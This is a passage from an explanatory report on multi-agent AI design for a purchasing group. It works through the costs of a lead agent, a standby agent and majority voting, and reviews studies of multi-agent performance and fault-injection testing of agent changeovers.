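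It may also become unclear which person is answerable. In Information Security Buzz, Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs warns that people who are supposed to be accountable for an agent can easily blame the AI. He is writing about agents in general, but a divided group gives people more ways to shift blame, because each person can blame an agent that someone else looks after.

The purchasing company should therefore name a person to answer for each kind of decision it lets an agent make. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The person who answers for payments should be able to stop them without asking the person who answers for suppliers.

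That person also needs a record of which agent did what. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the agency recommends making each action attributable to a particular system or user. Succession makes this harder if the payment tool logs every approval under the role "lead", because the log cannot show whether A or B approved the monitors. The tool should record the agent's own identity, its term, and the person who gave it the authority to approve.

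## When is dividing authority worth its cost?

Dividing authority is worth its cost when it prevents bigger losses than it causes. If several agents judge every order, the company pays for more model calls and waits longer for decisions. If one agent judges them all, the company loses money whenever that agent is wrong or absent. The company can compare designs by adding up four costs:

total cost = running cost + losses from wrong decisions + losses from missed decisions + cost of delay.

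### The purchasing group's monthly costs

Suppose the group makes 1,000 decisions a month. The lead gets 2 per cent of them wrong and is absent 1 per cent of the time, and each deputy gets 6 per cent wrong. A wrong decision costs £500, a missed one costs £200, and each judgement by an agent costs £1. These figures are invented, and for now the example leaves out any cost of delay.

A lead without a backup decides 990 orders and misses ten:

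990 × £1 + 990 × 0.02 × £500 + 10 × £200 = £12,890.

If a standby takes over at once whenever the lead is absent, it decides the other ten orders:

1,000 × £1 + (990 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.06) × £500 = £11,200.

The standby saves £1,690 a month, so it is worth having if its upkeep, including tests, costs less than that.

In a three-agent vote, all three judge every order and two votes decide. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong when both deputies are wrong, or when the lead and exactly one deputy are wrong:

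0.06² + 0.02 × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.00586.

Ignoring absences, the vote costs

3,000 × £1 + 1,000 × 0.00586 × £500 ≈ £5,930.

Counting the lead's absences would add only about £200, mostly because the two deputies would sometimes disagree and miss a decision.

Now suppose that 1.5 percentage points of every agent's errors come from causes that mislead all three. On the remaining 98.5 per cent of orders, the lead is wrong 0.51 per cent of the time (0.005/0.985) and each deputy 4.57 per cent (0.045/0.985). The majority is then wrong with probability

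0.015 + 0.985 × (0.0457² + 0.0051 × 2 × 0.0457 × 0.9543) ≈ 0.0175,

and the vote costs

3,000 × £1 + 1,000 × 0.0175 × £500 = £11,750.

| Design | Judgements | Wrong decisions | Missed decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | £990 | £9,900 | £2,000 | £12,890 |
| Lead with standby, before upkeep | £1,000 | £10,200 | £0 | £11,200 |
| Vote, independent errors | £3,000 | £2,930 | Not counted | £5,930 |
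| Vote, partly shared errors | £3,000 | £8,750 | Not counted | £11,750 |

Each agent is as accurate in the last row as in the one above it, but the vote costs nearly twice as much, which makes it more expensive than the standby. The vote loses its advantage once the agents share about 1.4 percentage points of their errors. The standby's cost does not change, because only one agent decides at a time. Models often make the same mistakes, so the company should measure the overlap before it pays for a vote.

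### Stakes, ability, speed and idle time

A vote makes sense when a mistake would be expensive and the company could not undo it. A vote costs £2 more per order than the lead's judgement alone. While the lead is working, that is worth paying if a mistake costs more than about £140 and the voters' errors are independent. With the shared errors described above, the threshold rises to about £800. If the company can cancel a wrong order for £50, the vote is not worthwhile in either case.

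The company can therefore save money by voting only on some orders. Suppose a mistake costs £100 on 900 of the orders and £4,100 on the other 100, which keeps the average at £500. With partly shared errors and no absences, relying on the lead alone costs £11,000 a month and voting on every order costs £11,750. Voting on only the 100 expensive orders costs about £10,170.

The deputies also have to be accurate enough. If errors are independent, the vote is more accurate than the lead as long as each deputy is wrong less than 12.5 per cent of the time, and the gain covers the extra £2 as long as each is wrong less than about 11 per cent of the time. Giving the lead a heavier vote would not help with worse deputies, because the best weights would let the lead decide alone.

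The gap in ability also matters when the deputy is a standby. On average, a decision costs £11 if the lead makes it (£1 + 0.02 × £500) and £31 if a deputy does (£1 + 0.06 × £500). If an order can wait until the lead returns, the deputy should decide it only if waiting would cost more than the £20 difference. When a mistake costs £5,000, the difference rises to £200, so a weak deputy should leave more of these orders for the lead or a person.

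Delay can cancel out the benefit of a vote. If errors are independent, voting saves about £5.27 per order compared with the standby. If voting takes ten minutes longer, that saving is lost once an hour's delay costs more than about £32 per order. The group has plenty of time to vote when a supplier holds its price until Friday, but not when an auction closes in five minutes.

Small delays can also grow as agents wait for each other. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes tests that delayed one model call by one second. A simple group with a planner and a coder took about one second longer to finish, while ChatDev, the simulated software company, took an average of 48 seconds longer. The median increase for ChatDev was 14 seconds, so a few slow runs raised the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation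 between runs.

The value of a standby depends on what an idle hour costs and how long each outage lasts. In the example, the lead is absent for about seven hours a month, and an idle hour costs about £270. If those seven hours are one long outage, a standby that takes over after ten minutes prevents nearly all the missed decisions. If they are 40 or so outages of ten minutes each, the standby never takes over and saves nothing.

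Rare disasters can be hard to see in an average. If one wrong order could bankrupt the company, the company may reasonably require a vote or a person's approval for orders of that size, even when this costs more on average.

### What Google's study found

The calculation assumes that three agents do the same work as one at three times the cost, but having to divide and discuss a job also changes the quality of the work. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this in a study published in December 2025. *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the study's first version covered 180 experiments on four sets of tasks. The researchers later expanded it to 260 combinations of model, task and design on six sets.

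They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: workers under a lead, equals that debate, a mixture of the two, and independent agents whose results an aggregator combines. They gave every setup the same tools and instructions and tried to match the amount of reasoning. The table's last column shows relative changes, so a rise from 35 to 63 per cent appears as +81 per cent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Success with a lead and workers | Change across the four kinds of group |
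|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −70% to −39% |

Groups did best on financial analysis because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and a lead could combine their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A group gave the recipe to one agent, had another check supplies that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The agents spent much of their budget on messages.

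In the purchasing group, several agents can collect quotes from different suppliers at once, but choosing a supplier, checking its contract and paying the deposit have to happen in order. The study suggests dividing the search for quotes among several agents and leaving the later steps to one agent.

Discussion also became more expensive as groups grew. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a lead with its workers took 27.7. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of turns, where n is the number of agents:

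turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the group nearly triples the turns. These figures are extrapolations from averages, and designs with the same number of agents differed widely.

### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They derived this from a statistical model of success that includes the terms

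0.040 × A − 0.236 × A × P,

where A measures the number of agents and P the single agent's accuracy, both on a standardised scale. More agents help as long as 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, which means as long as P is below 0.17. On the ordinary scale, that is about 45 per cent.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which includes zero. The 0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. The effect of single-agent accuracy remains significant, but alone it shows only that groups do better on tasks that a single agent does more accurately.

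The rule correctly predicted whether the best kind of group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but each combination had only 20 tasks, so the individual results are imprecise. The table also includes exceptions, such as command-line tasks, where adding a lead made results worse even though a single agent scored well below 45 per cent. Debate among equals slightly improved results on office tasks, even though a single agent scored well above that level.

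The study used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). All three developers have since released stronger models. If the rule is roughly right, a single agent is now enough for more tasks than it was then.

### Whether later work agrees

Later studies mostly agree that groups often do no better than one agent, but they do not confirm the threshold. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six models. They compared a single agent with a group of three, in which a lead spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy.

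In the main analysis, the group's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the group's rate was still lower, by 13 and 22 points. Even without a spending limit, the group at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The adviser did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, though doing so was one of the main reasons to include it.

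These results may understate how well groups perform in general, because the group tested had a design fault. Its lead could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of the changes it ordered went through exactly as written. In one comparison that had been nearly tied, the group won by 10 points when a different simulated customer was used.

Some of the gains in earlier studies may come from having more attempts at a problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, including Google's. On average, groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent that could also answer several times or use a similar budget. In one example, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, before the debate, 74.7 per cent. The purchasing company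 should therefore try a vote without discussion first, since it is cheaper and may be more accurate.

The same paper proves that if every agent has the same information, their messages cannot add information about the right answer. The messages can still help a model use the information it has, but so can letting one agent think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with groups on questions that required combining several facts. With equal amounts of reasoning, single agents matched or beat groups.

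### The case for one strong lead and a tested standby

These studies test whether several agents do better work while all of them are running. A company may instead want a second agent so that it can keep buying laptops when the first one stops. A standby agent can provide this backup without taking part in everyday decisions, so it avoids most of the coordination losses that Kim and colleagues measured.

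A single lead also sees the whole order, and staff know which agent made each decision. In the example, this design is cheaper than voting if the agents make enough of the same errors, and two weak deputies can never outvote a strong lead. It is a sensible default for frequent decisions that the company can reverse.

The main weakness of using a standby is that it does nothing about the lead's own mistakes, which account for £9,900 of the £11,200. An ordinary program that compares each order with the original request may be the best addition. If it caught a quarter of the wrong orders at almost no cost, it would save about £2,550 a month, more than the standby saves.

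The lead agent may also matter less than companies expect. Kim and colleagues found that on web research tasks, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong lead, for all three developers' models. But this was a small test on one set of tasks, and *Recognize Your Orchestrator* found large differences between leads.

### Removing an agent on purpose

A backup is worth maintaining only if it works, which is why AWS warns against leaving backups untested. On its guide's five-level maturity scale, a company with a documented backup for each critical agent is at level three, while scheduled tests that deliberately cause failures belong to level four.

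If an untested standby has only a 50 per cent chance of working, its expected saving in the example falls from £1,690 to £845 a month. It could also cause harm. If the changeover leads the group to pay a £31,000 deposit twice, the mistake cancels about 18 months of savings at the full £1,690 rate.

Engineers call such tests fault injection, or chaos engineering when they run them on live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures on purpose. A company new to these tests can begin with a copy of the system that cannot spend real money.

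In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) shut down agents at random while groups of agents were building programs with graphical interfaces. MetaGPT, which had no way to replace lost agents, succeeded on 70.5 per cent of tasks normally and 7.4 per cent when agents were shut down. The success rate of the researchers' own system fell from 75.3 to 71.1 per cent. In their system, a small program attached to each agent detects when the agent stops responding, and a separate agent then creates a replacement with the same role. The group therefore depends on the agent that creates replacements. All the agents in the tests ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

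The purchasing company could stop its lead, A, halfway through a test order and measure the following:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time to recover | Minutes from A's last completed step until B makes a decision that the tools accept |
| Work lost | Steps that B repeats, and steps that nobody completes |
| Wrong actions during the change | Repeated payments, conflicting orders, and instructions from A that a tool accepts after B has taken over |
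| Failures nobody noticed | Orders marked as complete although a step is missing |

The last row comes from *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with failed tools. In some of its tests with several failures at once, agents finished but silently skipped steps, so a quick recovery time would mean little in those tests.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a test that stops the process after several steps without deleting anything. The replacement should be able to tell from the saved records alone what is finished, what remains, and which outside actions may or may not have happened. If it cannot tell whether a payment went through, it can stop to ask a person and still pass. Rerunning the whole task is risky because, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out, the agent may produce different output and repeat its outside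 actions.

The test should also bring A back and check that the payment tool rejects A's old approval. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, demonstrates a similar check. When a restarted agent sends a command based on outdated information or an expired lease, the lead rejects the command until the agent has updated its information and obtained new permission.

One successful test is weak evidence that a changeover is reliable. A changeover that fails one time in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing one test but only about an 11 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. Tests are cheap in this example, since a fifteen-minute pause costs about £70 in missed decisions plus staff time. To compare two designs fairly, the company should cause the same failures at the same points in both, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model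 Systems* (2026) does.

### OrchestraBench and faults that retrying cannot fix

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when an agent passes on something wrong, which shutting down agents does not test. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of calculations with known answers, into which they inserted five kinds of fault. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. They ran each fault 30 times in each version.

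| Fault | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instructions are unclear | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier information is wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the model could do the calculation itself. Retrying did not help with the last three faults, because the wrong information remained and the model repeated the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic.

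Apart from tool failures, a fault affected about 0.9 later steps in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. Much of this follows from the design, since each step used the result of the one before. When the researchers gave the model a trusted value from the previous step, it recovered from 67 per cent of these faults, compared with 8 per cent when it had to find the error without that value.

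OrchestraBench has important limits as a test of agent groups because a single model played all the roles and the researchers simulated the faults by changing its instructions. They also did not remove any agent or test a succession. The results still suggest that replacing a lead will not fix an order if the successor inherits the same wrong information.

The purchasing company can test this while simulating a crash. Staff could change the quantity in A's record of a test order from 400 laptops to 4,000, stop A, and let B take over. If B orders 4,000, it took over successfully, but the company still needs to make it check the department's original request.
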